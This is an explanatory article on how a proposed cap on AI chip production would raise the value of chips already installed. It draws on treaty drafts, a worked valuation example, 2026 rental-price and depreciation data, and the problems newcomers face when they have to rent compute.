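# Windfall gains and entrenchment of existing compute holders under a cap on AI chip production

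## How a cap on new chips would raise the value of old ones

A production cap on AI chips is a binding limit on how many new chips manufacturers may make in a given period. Researchers have proposed such caps to slow the development of the most capable AI systems, which need enormous numbers of these chips, but no government has adopted one. A cap would directly limit only new chips, but it would also raise the value of *installed chips*, the ones already at work in data centers when the cap began. Fewer new chips would compete with the old ones, so owners could charge more for them and keep them in service longer.

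An *incumbent holder* is a company or state that owns installed chips, or controls them under a long contract, when the cap begins. A *latecomer* is a developer or country that needs computing power but held little at that date. The incumbent would earn a *scarcity rent*, which is income above an asset's normal return, earned because supply cannot expand. It would also receive a *windfall*, which is a rise in the asset's value caused by a rule or event rather than by the holder's own efforts. Taxi licences, fishing quotas and airport slots have enriched early holders in the same ways. Since no chip cap exists, much of the evidence on how such gains work comes from those older markets.

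### Chips, clusters and rent by the hour

An AI chip, also called an accelerator or a GPU, is a specialised processor for training or running AI models. Nvidia's H100 is the usual standard of comparison. It performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and has 80 gigabytes of fast memory. *Training* means adjusting a model's internal numbers until it performs well, and *inference* means running the finished model for users. An H100 can do both, which matters a good deal for its value under a cap.

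A single chip is too slow to train a frontier AI model, so developers wire thousands together into clusters. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, calculate that sixteen H100s would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, or about $31,000 each.

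Many developers rent chips instead of buying them. Cloud companies such as CoreWeave charge by the chip-hour, the use of one chip for one hour. When supply is growing, the hourly rate for a given chip tends to fall as it ages, because factories keep adding to the stock and each new generation does more work for the same money and electricity. Old chips have to compete with all the newer ones. The whole windfall would come from a production cap weakening that competition.

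### What a production cap could look like

AI chips are easier to cap than most goods because so few firms make them, and a regulator could count most of the world's output at a handful of plants. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, fabricates around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch firm ASML is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print them. Three companies supply the high-bandwidth memory.

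*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes the most literal version of a cap. Governments would agree on a ceiling for chip production, divide it into national quotas and license manufacturers to produce up to their share. They could move the ceiling as risks, demand or stockpiles changed, and a firm that exceeded its quota could be fined, lose its licence or lose access to lithography machines and design software. The models for this scheme include the US Drug Enforcement Administration's quotas for controlled substances, OPEC's oil production targets, and the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, which used subsidies and penalties to get American farmers to grow less. OPEC and the 1933 Act both restricted output to support prices. The proposed cap would also raise prices, though only as a by-product.

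Any quota also needs a rule for dividing it. The most common rule is *grandfathering*, which lets existing holders keep what they have or allocates rights in proportion to past holdings. Under a chip cap, governments might allocate production quotas to manufacturers according to past output. They would also grandfather the owners of installed chips by leaving those chips alone.

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI-safety organisation, have written the fullest treaty text. Their draft agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Under Article VI, an international technical body would track every new AI chip from fabrication until its installation in a declared facility, and production would stop at any plant that the body could not monitor. These rules would still let total output grow, but paragraph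 7 allows the agreement's Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, to limit annual production. The limit is meant to stop a country from building up so much capacity that it could quit the agreement and race ahead. It should still leave room to replace ageing chips and for "modest expansion for approved applications". In their commentary, Scher and colleagues say that if monitoring production and preventing smuggling proved infeasible, governments could instead ban all new AI chips, though this would also sacrifice the benefits of harmless uses.

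The size of the windfall would vary widely across these versions. Tracking alone would create little scarcity, a ceiling set at replacement level would freeze the stock, and a ban would shrink it each year as chips wore out. The windfall would also depend on what the cap counts. Paragraph 7 refers to production of AI chips and leaves open whether a more powerful chip uses up more of the limit. If the cap limited the number of chips, manufacturers could still make each one better, so old chips would continue to become outdated, though more slowly. A cap on total computing capacity would restrain both numbers and quality, and would protect the value of old chips far more. The paragraph also does not specify who may buy the replacements. If each holder could replace its own worn-out chips, the right to do so would become valuable.

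Article V of the MIRI draft would give countries 120 days to bring every cluster with more capacity than sixteen H100s into declared, monitored facilities, but according to the commentary, governments would not have to take ownership of the chips. Large data centers would stay where they are, in private hands. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States might do this through the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which lets the government seize private property for public purposes if it pays appropriate compensation.

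The cap raises a question about windfalls because the chips are privately owned. If the state bought them before the cap began, the public would collect the gain. Timing would matter a lot, because once the market had priced in the cap, owners might claim compensation for a rise in value that the government's own policy had caused.

Even among people who want to restrain AI, only a minority propose capping chip production. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, compared eight proposals for international agreements and found production caps in only two, by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Scher and colleagues. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on the MIRI plan, keeps the tracking of new chips and the monitored data centers but does not include a production cap among its key elements.

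In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers published a working paper proposing a "hardwired pause", which members of the group summarise in Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*. Manufacturers would stop making chips capable of training frontier models and make inference-only chips instead, including some with an approved model's structure and weights fixed in the circuit. Once enough of these existed, governments would phase out the older training-capable chips. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher who co-wrote the paper, suggests a pause of perhaps ten years in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Of the proposals, this one comes closest to halting production of today's chips outright. It is also the hardest on incumbent holders, because they could keep their existing training-capable chips only until the phase-out.

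American politicians and AI executives have mostly proposed rules for AI models and their developers, and none of the measures described here would limit chip production. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled in September 2026, would prohibit superintelligent systems, freeze work on the most advanced models and require developers to hold a federal charter, according to Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders plans to revive the bill when the new Congress meets in January. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an outline of his own proposals on 30 November 2026. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* lists risk assessments,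 independent testing, embedded evaluators, safety thresholds and a possible waiting period of 60 to 90 days among its measures.

### A freeze on data centers

One American bill restricts physical infrastructure, and people could easily mistake it for a chip cap. Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the US Senate on 25 March 2026, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a House version on 24 June. The bill forbids the "construction or upgrading of new or existing artificial intelligence data centers". It covers sites that develop or run AI models at scale, as well as sites with a capacity above 20 megawatts that either can supply 20 kilowatts to a single rack or use liquid cooling.

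The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that required federal approval of AI products before release, ensured that workers shared in the economic gains, and prevented new data centers from raising household electricity bills, harming the environment or being built against the local community's wishes. One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium explicitly. A separate export ban would start on the day of enactment and has no end date. Under it, the Commerce Department would block exports of computing hardware for AI use to any country for as long as that country lacked comparable laws. Manufacturers could still make as many chips as they liked.

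Chipmakers would have trouble finding data centers to put their chips in, though. Under a production cap, a chipmaker sells fewer chips but can charge more for each. Under the bill, it would lose much of its market at home and many of its customers abroad, without higher prices to make up for it. Unsold chips might pile up in warehouses while space in working data centers became more valuable.

The bill does not define "upgrading", and the meaning of that word would determine how much the scarcity raises the value of chips already installed. If it covers any exchange of old chips for new, existing American sites could keep only the chips they have, and those chips would gain value much as they would under a production cap. If owners may swap chips as long as the building, power supply and cooling stay the same, they would keep installing new ones. Rates for old chips would then keep falling,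 and the scarcity rent would go to the building and its grid connection. The sponsors' summary, in the Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), refers to the "expansion" of existing data centers, which sounds narrower than the text of the bill. The Office of Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) reports that more than 100 local communities already had moratoriums of some kind on sites and that 12 states were considering one.

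### What an installed chip is worth

A chip is worth the income that it will bring its owner, less the cost of running it, with distant years counting for less than near ones. In symbols:

V = (R₁ − C)/(1 + r) + (R₂ − C)/(1 + r)² + … + (R_T − C)/(1 + r)^T

V is the chip's value today, R is its rental income each year, and C is its yearly running cost, which covers electricity, cooling, space and staff. The discount rate r is the return the owner could expect from a comparable investment, and T is the number of years the chip stays in service. A cap can raise both R and T.

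In an invented example, a chip rents for $2.50 an hour and is rented 80% of the time, so it brings in $17,520 over the 8,760 hours in a year. Running it costs $5,000 a year. Rental income falls by 25% a year without a cap and stays flat with one. The table gives each year's income after running costs, discounted to today's value at 10% a year.

| Year | Rental income without cap ($) | Net value today, without cap ($) | Net value today, with cap ($) | Gain ($) |
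|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17,520 | 11,382 | 11,382 | 0 |
| 2 | 13,140 | 6,727 | 10,347 | 3,620 |
| 3 | 9,855 | 3,648 | 9,406 | 5,758 |
| 4 | 7,391 | 1,633 | 8,551 | 6,918 |
| 5 | 5,543 | 337 | 7,774 | 7,437 |
| 6 | out of service | 0 | 7,067 | 7,067 |
| 7 | out of service | 0 | 6,425 | 6,425 |
| 8 | out of service | 0 | 5,841 | 5,841 |
| Total | | 23,727 | 66,793 | 43,066 |

A cap would raise the chip's value over five years from about $23,700 to about $47,500, or to $66,800 if the owner runs it for eight years. Of the $43,100 gain in the eight-year case, $23,700 comes from higher rent during the first five years and $19,300 from the three extra years of service.

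Without a cap, the chip would earn about $4,160 in year six, less than the $5,000 it costs to run, so a sensible owner would switch it off even if it still worked perfectly. Owners usually retire old chips for this reason, before the chips break. A cap lengthens the chips' working lives by keeping their income above their running costs for longer.

For a holder of 10,000 chips, the same calculation gives $237 million without the cap and $668 million with it. Of the $431 million gain, $237 million comes from higher rent and $193 million from longer life. A cluster of that size draws roughly 10 megawatts, and the largest data centers have more than ten times as many chips. Koopmanschap and Barten, citing the research group Epoch AI, put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. The gain per chip in this example is invented, so multiplying it by that number would not give a meaningful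 total, but a gain of just $1,000 a chip across the whole stock would come to $20 billion.

Flat rent is a guess, and rents could rise if demand for AI kept growing while the number of chips stayed fixed. If rents rose 10% a year, the chip would be worth about $100,700 over eight years.

The owner would not have to wait eight years for the money, because buyers who expected the cap to last would pay for the chip's expected future income up front. Economists call this *capitalisation*. In the example, a tenant pays the same in year one with or without the cap, but the chip's resale price would jump from $23,700 to $66,800 as soon as buyers believed the cap would hold. Whoever owned the chip that day would take the whole gain. A company that bought it a week later for $66,800 would look like a privileged incumbent but would have received no windfall, because it would earn 10% a year on its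 money, the same as on any comparable investment.

### What shrinks or reverses the gain

The example assumes that owners may use their chips as they please, but proposals that include a cap tend to restrict use as well. The MIRI draft bans the largest training runs, which are one of the main reasons to want a big cluster. Its Article VII would let the technical body limit chips' speed, the precision of their calculations and the bandwidth between them, so that inspectors could tell permitted inference from forbidden training. If inspectors could not be sure how an owner was using some chips, the owner would have to switch them off. Each of these rules would lower what a tenant would pay for the chips.

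In the example, the holder breaks even with the uncapped case if rent stays flat at about $1.35 an hour for eight years. If limits on use pushed the rate below that, a drop of roughly 46% from $2.50, the holder would be worse off than with no cap and no restrictions. A package like MIRI's could therefore raise or lower the value of installed chips. Scher and colleagues see continued use of existing models as a benefit that would draw countries into the agreement, and the income from that use would support the chips' value.

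The hardwired pause would reduce the gain in two ways. Inference-only chips would compete with older chips for inference, the only work open to both, and the phase-out would end the older chips' income on a fixed date. Even if rents stayed flat until that date, a chip that had to retire after two years would be worth about $21,700, less than the $23,700 it would be worth without a cap. If it could run for three years, it would be worth $31,100, so incumbents would have good reason to argue about the length of the transition.

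Weaker demand would lower the value of old chips, as limits on use would. What tenants will pay depends on what they can earn from AI, so a slump in AI spending would lower rents however few chips the factories made. Better software has a less certain effect. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model to a given standard falls by a factor of three each year. Developers might respond by renting fewer chips, or find so many new uses that they rent more. The MIRI draft would also restrict much of the research behind those improvements.

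The gain also depends on how long people expect the cap to last. Almost all of the gain in the table comes after year two, so owners gain very little from a cap that nobody expects to survive. If buyers and sellers expected governments to lift the cap after two years, and rents to drop immediately to their no-cap level, the chip would be worth only $27,300, a gain of $3,600 instead of $43,100.

Some caps would be harder to undo than others, and chip prices would presumably reflect this. Under the MIRI draft, the Executive Council can take new decisions only by consensus, so a limit without an expiry date would stay in force if only the United States or only China wanted to end it, unless one of them left the agreement. Closing factories would also make a cap slower to reverse. Scher and colleagues think that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild its AI infrastructure if governments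 had decommissioned both the existing chips and the supply chain. If a ban closed only the factories, installed chips would remain scarce for some time after its repeal.

Chips also break, and because fewer survive to each later year, failures would most reduce the value of the extra years of service. If 5% of the surviving chips failed at the end of each year, the average chip would be worth about $57,600 under the cap and $22,700 without it, so the gain would drop from $43,100 to $34,900. Owners would normally strip broken machines for parts when new ones were hard to get. The MIRI draft would forbid them to salvage or resell components without permission, and would treat a broken chip as a working one until officials had certified its destruction. Those rules make sense as protection against smuggling, but they would make it harder to keep an ageing fleet running.

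Lastly, a chip's owner may already have signed away much of the gain. Suppose that before anyone expected a cap, a cloud company leased the chip to an AI developer for five years at a fixed $1.61 an hour, for the same number of hours as in the example. Over the five years, that rate has the same present value as the falling rents both sides then expected. If a cap then keeps the market rate at $2.50, the tenant pays 89 cents an hour less than its rivals. This saves it about $6,260 a year, which is worth $23,700 over the life of the lease. The tenant therefore gets the entire gain from higher rent, and the owner gets only the $19,300 from years six to eight, when the lease has ended and it can charge the market rate.

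This is why a company that controls chips by long contract counts as an incumbent holder even if it owns none. Its position depends on the length of the lease, whether the owner may raise the price, and whether the tenant may sublet. A developer that rents by the hour has no protection against a price increase and would pay the full $2.50 from the first day.

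## The 2026 compute shortage and the price of older chips

In 2026 the rent on many AI chips rose as they aged, although no government had limited production. Demand for AI services had outgrown the supply of working chips, so owners of older ones could charge more. The shortage is the closest real case to the scarcity a production cap would create, and its prices can be compared with the steady $2.50 an hour charged for the hypothetical chip.

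### How rents moved

Until late 2025, chip rents were falling as usual. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, cut its prices for several kinds of Nvidia chip by up to 45% in June 2025, Arpu reports. The H100 had been on the market since 2022, and Nvidia was already selling a newer generation, Blackwell, that does the same work at a much lower cost. Most of the industry expected Blackwell to push H100 rents down further.

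The price of a one-year H100 rental contract rose almost 40%, from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Some owners were renewing H100 contracts at the rate the customer had agreed to two or three years earlier. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month and checks their answers against actual deals. It also sells price data and arranges some rentals, so it has a commercial interest in this market.

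Rents for short-term use began to rise sharply later, in April. Sternstein (2026), in *Charts of the Week*, a newsletter of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), charts prices collected by the data company Ornn. Every chip model in the series, including the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, cost more to rent in October than in January.

Sternstein also compares rents with a straight line that falls to zero over six years, and finds them 9% to 143% above it. A rent can fall and still be above this line. For example, if a chip rented for $3 an hour when new, the line would be at $1.50 after three years. A rent of $2.31 at that point would be 54% above the line, but 23% lower than when the chip was new.

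Some press accounts confused the two measures. A Russian article, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026), gives 143% as the rise in H200 rents since January, but in Sternstein's post that figure is the largest gap above the line. Asianet Newsable gives the rise as 160%. The table takes the rises from Asianet Newsable and the gaps from the Russian article, assuming that its writer copied the numbers correctly but mislabeled them.

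| Chip | Rise in rent since January 2026 | Rent above the six-year straight line |
|---|---|---|
| H200 (2024) | 160% | 143% |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 120% | 111% |
| RTX PRO 6000 (Blackwell, for workstations) | about 65% | 73% |
| H100 (2022) | 35% | 54% |
| A100 (2020) | some rise, no figure given | 9% |

The newer chips gained the most. Sternstein concedes that rents for the A100 and H100 had spent more time below the line than above it, so a company that bought either chip early had some poor years before the good one.

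Rents also fell at times during 2026. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* reports that H100 and B200 rents fell to about 23% below their January level during the first quarter, though the article may have mislabelled that figure too. According to Tunguz, the B200's rent on Ornn's index then rose from $2.31 an hour in early March to $4.95 about six weeks later. H200 rents jumped in late May, fell by about a quarter and then rose again. SemiAnalysis' one-year contract price was rising in the first quarter while Ornn's short-term prices seem to have fallen, so the two kinds of rent can move in opposite directions for months.

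Even in a single month, an H100 had several rental prices. In mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported an index of completed rentals at $2.74 an hour and a median advertised price of $3.53. Westenberg's *Is Compute the New Oil?* notes that AWS was charging $5.97 an hour for H100s reserved in blocks, up from $5.19 in August. These prices cover different services and customers, but the gap between the lowest and the highest comes to about $28,000 a year for a chip in constant use. A government measuring the windfall from a cap would have to decide which price to use.

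It also matters who publishes the prices. Ornn tracks rents for spare chips and also finds tenants for them, and a16z's crypto arm led a $33 million investment in it in June, according to Newcomer's *Compute Crunch?*. When a16z charts Ornn's data to argue that old chips are holding their value, it is promoting a company it partly owns. Ornn's rival Silicon Data sells only data, though its backers are also technology investors. S&P Global Energy, which has long published reference prices for oil and gas, announced daily assessments of rents for four Nvidia chips around the start of December. These assessments may in time provide a more neutral record.

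The latest news suggests that rental prices are falling. In late November SemiAnalysis told clients that SpaceX, which rents out chips from its own AI data centers, had cut its quotes for short rentals of small Blackwell clusters from about $15 to $15.50 an hour to $10 to $12. SpaceX was also offering H200s for early 2027 at about $5, some 23% below what tenants had paid that Monday, according to 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*. Those H200s belong to a cluster of about 50,000 that the AI developer Anthropic rents and might not keep.

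Analysts disagree about what the cuts mean. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, sees them as an early sign of a glut. New Street Research, cited in CafeF's *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026), says SpaceX was only bringing small customers closer to the prices that Anthropic and Google already paid. Neither Anthropic nor SpaceX has confirmed that the H200 contract will end, and Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, says Anthropic will very probably keep renting and wants more capacity.

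### The price of the chips themselves

If buyers expect higher rents to last, they should pay more for the chip itself, and there is some sign that they do. Multiplayer.it's *Le GPU non perdono valore* reports Silicon Data figures that put a B200's resale value at 158% of its launch price. It also reports that A100s and H100s are worth well above what straight-line depreciation over three or five years would imply. This is weak evidence for the oldest chips, though, because an A100 bought in 2020 would have depreciated to zero by 2025 on a five-year schedule, and any resale price would exceed that.

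Used A100s have no clear market price. Laurent (2026), in *Used AI GPU Prices 2026*, found refurbished 40 GB cards at about $7,800, while a Reddit commenter put used ones at $2,000 to $4,000. Laurent warns that such figures are particular sellers' asking prices and do not establish a market-wide price.

Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* argues that the market for used AI chips will stay thin. A buyer of used H100s also needs power, cooling, networking and skilled staff, and most companies that have all of these would be the sellers. The paper also predicted that once Blackwell was available in volume, H100s would not be worth running at any rental price where power was scarce. The rents of 2026 are strong evidence against that prediction, but the point about who can buy used chips still holds.

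CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale, which rent out AI chips, bought their chips with loans that forbid them to sell the servers in the ordinary course of business, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *The Second Contract* (2026). They therefore have to gain from scarcity through rent, mainly through the rate they can get when a chip's first rental contract ends.

In August 2026, CoreWeave's chief executive, Mike Intrator, said the company had signed a contract for A100s that runs into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch (Tom's Hardware, *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit*). The contract is good evidence that someone expects A100s to remain useful that long, but outsiders can't tell how profitable it is without knowing the price and the number of chips.

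### Useful life and reported profit

Whether old chips keep earning money matters a great deal to the companies' accounts. A company that buys a chip spreads the cost over the chip's *useful life*, the number of years it expects to use the chip, and deducts a share from its profit each year as depreciation.

Suppose a chip costs $30,000 and earns $12,000 a year after running costs. If the owner assumes a three-year useful life, it deducts $10,000 a year and reports an annual profit of $2,000. If it assumes six years, it deducts $5,000 a year and reports $7,000. The table shows the results if the chip stops earning after year three and if it keeps earning for all six years.

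| Outcome and useful life | Profit in each of years 1–3 ($) | Profit in year 4 ($) | Profit in each of years 5–6 ($) | Total ($) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops earning after year 3, three-year life | 2,000 | 0 | 0 | 6,000 |
| Stops earning after year 3, six-year life | 7,000 | −15,000 | 0 | 6,000 |
| Earns for six years, three-year life | 2,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 | 42,000 |
| Earns for six years, six-year life | 7,000 | 7,000 | 7,000 | 42,000 |

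The useful life an owner chooses for a chip changes when profit appears, but not the total in either case. An owner that chose six years for a chip that lasted three would report good profits followed by a large loss.

Companies depreciate similar equipment over quite different periods. In January 2025 Meta lengthened the assumed useful life of most of its servers and network equipment to 5.5 years, which cut its 2025 depreciation by $2.92 billion and added $2.59 billion to its net income, according to Feeley (2026), in *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*. Arpu reports that Amazon shortened the useful life of some of its equipment from six years to five because AI was developing faster, and expected this to reduce its 2025 operating income by about $700 million. Amazon also retired some equipment early, at a cost of about $920 million. Among the specialist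 companies, CoreWeave uses six years and its competitor Nebius uses four, according to Bizety's *GPU Depreciation*.

Michael Burry, an investor famous for betting against the American housing market before the 2008 crash, thinks the longer lives are misleading. In November 2025 he accused the largest cloud companies of understating their depreciation by $176 billion over 2026 to 2028. He argued that a chip could not stay valuable for five or six years when Nvidia was launching a new design roughly every year. *Depreciation* (DSHR, 2025) had made a similar argument a month earlier by comparing AI companies with Bitcoin miners, who spread the cost of their machines over five years when the machines had an economic life of about 16 months.

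Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, replied that A100s from six years earlier were still running at full utilization, according to Blockworks' *Friday charts*. This was a weak answer because the A100 was not yet six years old, Nvidia profits when customers believe its chips last, and a chip can be fully used even when it rents for very little. Her claim may also not have been true of the whole market. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* found that on 1 March 2026, customers were renting only 74% of the A100s that cloud companies offered on demand, though this excludes chips on long contracts.

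Six months later the figure was 90%. The rent rose 20% over the same period, even though cloud companies were offering 13% more A100s. Together with the H100 contracts, this is better evidence against Burry than anything Nvidia said. It does not settle the argument, because a company that bought chips in 2025 and depreciates them over six years is counting on them until 2031. In October 2026 Burry was still predicting trouble. IBTimes UK's *'Freefall': Ken Griffin's GPU Warning Gets Blunt Backing From Michael Burry* reports that he endorsed a warning from Ken Griffin, founder of the hedge fund Citadel, that rents would collapse if the industry installed more chips than customers needed.

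A production cap would probably prove Burry wrong, at least about chips that owners were still free to use. If fewer new chips arrived, a six-year depreciation period could be too short. Owners could then lengthen it, which would spread the remaining cost over more years and raise their reported profit before they collected any extra rent.

They could not report the rise in the chips' value. Under US accounting rules, a company records equipment at its purchase price, less depreciation so far. The company has to write the equipment down if it can no longer earn back that amount, but cannot write it up if it becomes more valuable. An auditor can check a purchase price against an invoice, whereas the resale value of an A100 is a matter of opinion, and managers who could write up their own assets would be tempted to overstate them. International rules do allow companies to revalue equipment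 upwards if they can measure its value reliably, but the increase is normally not counted in reported profit.

Suppose the owner of the $30,000 chip in the earlier example spreads its cost evenly over six years, so that after two years the chip is recorded at $20,000. A cap then raises the chip's yearly income after running costs from $12,000 to $20,000, and its resale price to $60,000. The owner reports no gain that day. Instead, it reports a profit of $15,000 a year over the next four years, up from $7,000, so the windfall appears gradually and looks like unusually good business. If the owner sells the chip, it reports a $40,000 profit immediately. The buyer has to spread the $60,000 price over the four remaining years, which leaves it a profit of $5,000 a year. The chip would therefore look three times as profitable for a company that held it before the cap as for one that bought it afterward,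 even though it earns the same income for both.

### How contract length divided the gain

Owners gained most from the shortage if their rental contracts ended soon after rents rose. SemiAnalysis names companies with short contracts and many H100s among the clearest winners. In November 2025 Intrator said that CoreWeave had re-rented a batch of H100s at 95% of the original price as soon as the first contract ended. A year later IREN said that it had contracted H100s at double the original price, according to Benzinga's *IREN Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript*. Both chip-rental companies were speaking to investors and chose which contracts to mention, so neither figure is an average.

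Tenants who had signed at the old rates benefited until their contracts ran out. A company that took a one-year H100 contract at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 was paying 65 cents an hour less than a company that signed in March, which would save it about $3,300 a chip over the remaining seven months. SemiAnalysis had heard of some tenants making money from the difference by dividing up the clusters they rented and subletting the parts.

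AI developers dominate the longest contracts, which last four or five years and each cover tens of thousands of chips. These deals make up a very large share of what the specialist rental companies sell. A jump in short-term rents therefore overstates how much owners as a group gained, because many of their chips were still earning rates agreed before the shortage. When older contracts ended, the same developers often renewed them, so those H100s and H200s did not become available to anyone else.

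Companies that use their own chips gained through lower costs rather than rental income, a less visible gain. Meta, for example, avoids the higher rents that some of its competitors face. Feeley recounts that in October 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the value of an H100 was "higher than it was last year" and that Meta would probably keep using its chips after it had fully depreciated them.

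In a rising market, an owner has to choose between a high rent now and a secure rent for years. One of IREN's new contracts runs for five years at $22 million a year for each megawatt of computing equipment, while a shorter one charges more than $40 million. The five-year customer also agreed to pay about 90% of the cost of the chips in advance. Part of its discount was therefore payment for lending IREN a large sum, and the rest was what IREN gave up for protection against a fall in rents. Musk has said that SpaceX rents out its capacity on short terms because its contracts keep renewing at higher prices. That policy pays well while rents rise, but it quickly exposed SpaceX to lower rents when the market weakened in November.

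If investors and tenants expected a cap, they would start bargaining over these terms before it took effect. Owners would try to keep contracts short or write in price increases, while AI developers would try to lock in today's rates for as long as possible. Large developers would have a head start because they are already used to signing multi-year contracts.

### How far the shortage resembles a cap

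The shortage began mainly because demand rose. SemiAnalysis attributes much of the rise to image and video generation and to AI agents, programs that call a model many times to carry out long tasks. On the supply side, memory chips became so expensive that server makers raised their prices sharply, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters. Yet the total stock of chips kept growing. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent $208.7 billion on data centers, chips and related equipment in the third quarter of 2026, which Westenberg puts at 84% more than a year earlier. High rents encouraged companies to add capacity, which should eventually bring rents down. Under a binding cap, chipmakers could not respond to high rents by making more chips.

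Long-term prices suggest that people in the market expected the shortage to ease. Ornn estimates that in August 2026 a five-year H100 contract cost about 60% as much per hour as a one-month contract. This implies that rents in years four and five would average only 47% of the one-month price, or 31% for the B200. In the invented example, rents in those two years averaged 37% of their first-year level without a cap and did not fall at all with one. Ornn's estimates are much closer to the case without a cap. They are only analysts' estimates, and long contracts are cheaper partly because they guarantee the owner an income, but the difference is still large enough to matter. Almost all of the gain in the example came after year two, and the 2026 shortage gave owners little reason to count on high rents that late.

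Share prices also suggest that investors did not expect the scarcity to last, because they should otherwise have paid more for companies that owned a lot of chips. In October, while rents were still high, shares in the rental companies CoreWeave and Nebius were among the hardest hit in a sell-off of AI companies, and Nvidia's fell by 7.6% over most of the month, according to Asianet Newsable. Investors doubted that heavy spending on AI would pay off and worried about the rental companies' debts. SemiAnalysis had noticed in the spring that the rental companies' shares were near the bottom of their recent range even though rents were rising.

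A lasting cap would remove the risk of the glut Griffin describes, but it would not necessarily lift every rental company's shares. Investors value a company like CoreWeave largely for its growth. In August it had $104 billion of contracted revenue still to come, and it might need new chips to earn much of it. If a cap kept it from getting those chips, CoreWeave would collect more for its old ones but fail to deliver on some of its new contracts. A company with many chips already installed and modest expansion plans would benefit more from a cap than one that had promised to double in size.

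Demand might also be lower under a cap than it was in 2026. Tunguz observes that B200 rents tended to jump after major new models were released, although this is only a correlation. The MIRI draft would ban the largest training runs, so developers would release fewer such models, and rents could well settle below their autumn 2026 levels even with fewer chips available.

Electricity also makes the 2026 shortage harder to compare with a production cap. According to IBTimes UK, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya blames high H100 rents on a lack of power for new data centers. When power is scarce, an owner who can get Blackwell chips has a strong reason to retire older ones, because the new chips use electricity far more efficiently. Under a production cap, few new chips would be available, so the owner would keep A100s running, and they would be worth more than in a power shortage.

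## New AI developers that must rent from cloud companies

A new AI developer usually owns no chips, so it has to rent them. When chips are scarce, rents rise and suppliers can choose their customers. Several of the largest suppliers build AI models themselves or own shares in companies that do, so under a production cap, a new developer might have to rent chips from its competitors.

### How suppliers share out scarce chips

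Newcomers can rent from two kinds of company. Amazon, Microsoft and Google run general-purpose clouds, which offer storage, databases and ordinary computing as well as AI chips. Specialists such as CoreWeave and Nebius, often called neoclouds, mainly rent out AI chips.

Small users tend to rent chips on demand, at a posted hourly price and with no commitment. SemiAnalysis says suppliers seldom change these prices, so when demand jumps, the chips run out before the price rises. In early 2026, on-demand capacity was sold out for every type of chip, and customers who had it would not give it up. When SemiAnalysis looked for a cluster of just 64 H100s or H200s, half the suppliers it asked had nothing left.

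Larger users sign contracts, and in a shortage the supplier can insist on a long term and a large advance payment. *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI* (Tunguz, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that CoreWeave raised its prices by 20% and its minimum contract from one year to three in spring 2026. The longer minimum probably shut out more small customers than the higher price did. Suppose a startup needs 64 H100s for one month. At $2.35 an hour per chip, the month costs about $110,000. A three-year contract at the same rate costs $3.95 million, or 36 times as much, and a supplier that wanted a fifth in advance would ask for $790,000. The startup could try to sublet the chips for the other 35 months, but it would lose money if rents fell.

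Suppliers have ordinary financial reasons for these terms. Neoclouds borrow against their long contracts, and lenders charge less when they trust the tenant to pay. SemiAnalysis describes deals in which a big cloud company with a top credit rating signs the lease, passes the chips on to an AI developer, and keeps a share of the revenue. A two-year-old startup can't give lenders the same assurance, even if it offers the same rent.

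### Chips in exchange for shares

A developer can also get chips by selling part of itself to a cloud company. The most detailed account of such deals is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two US competition agencies. In January 2024 the commission ordered five companies to hand over information on three partnerships. The table gives the sums that were public by the time of the report.

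| Partnership | Cloud company's investment | Developer's promised cloud spending |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
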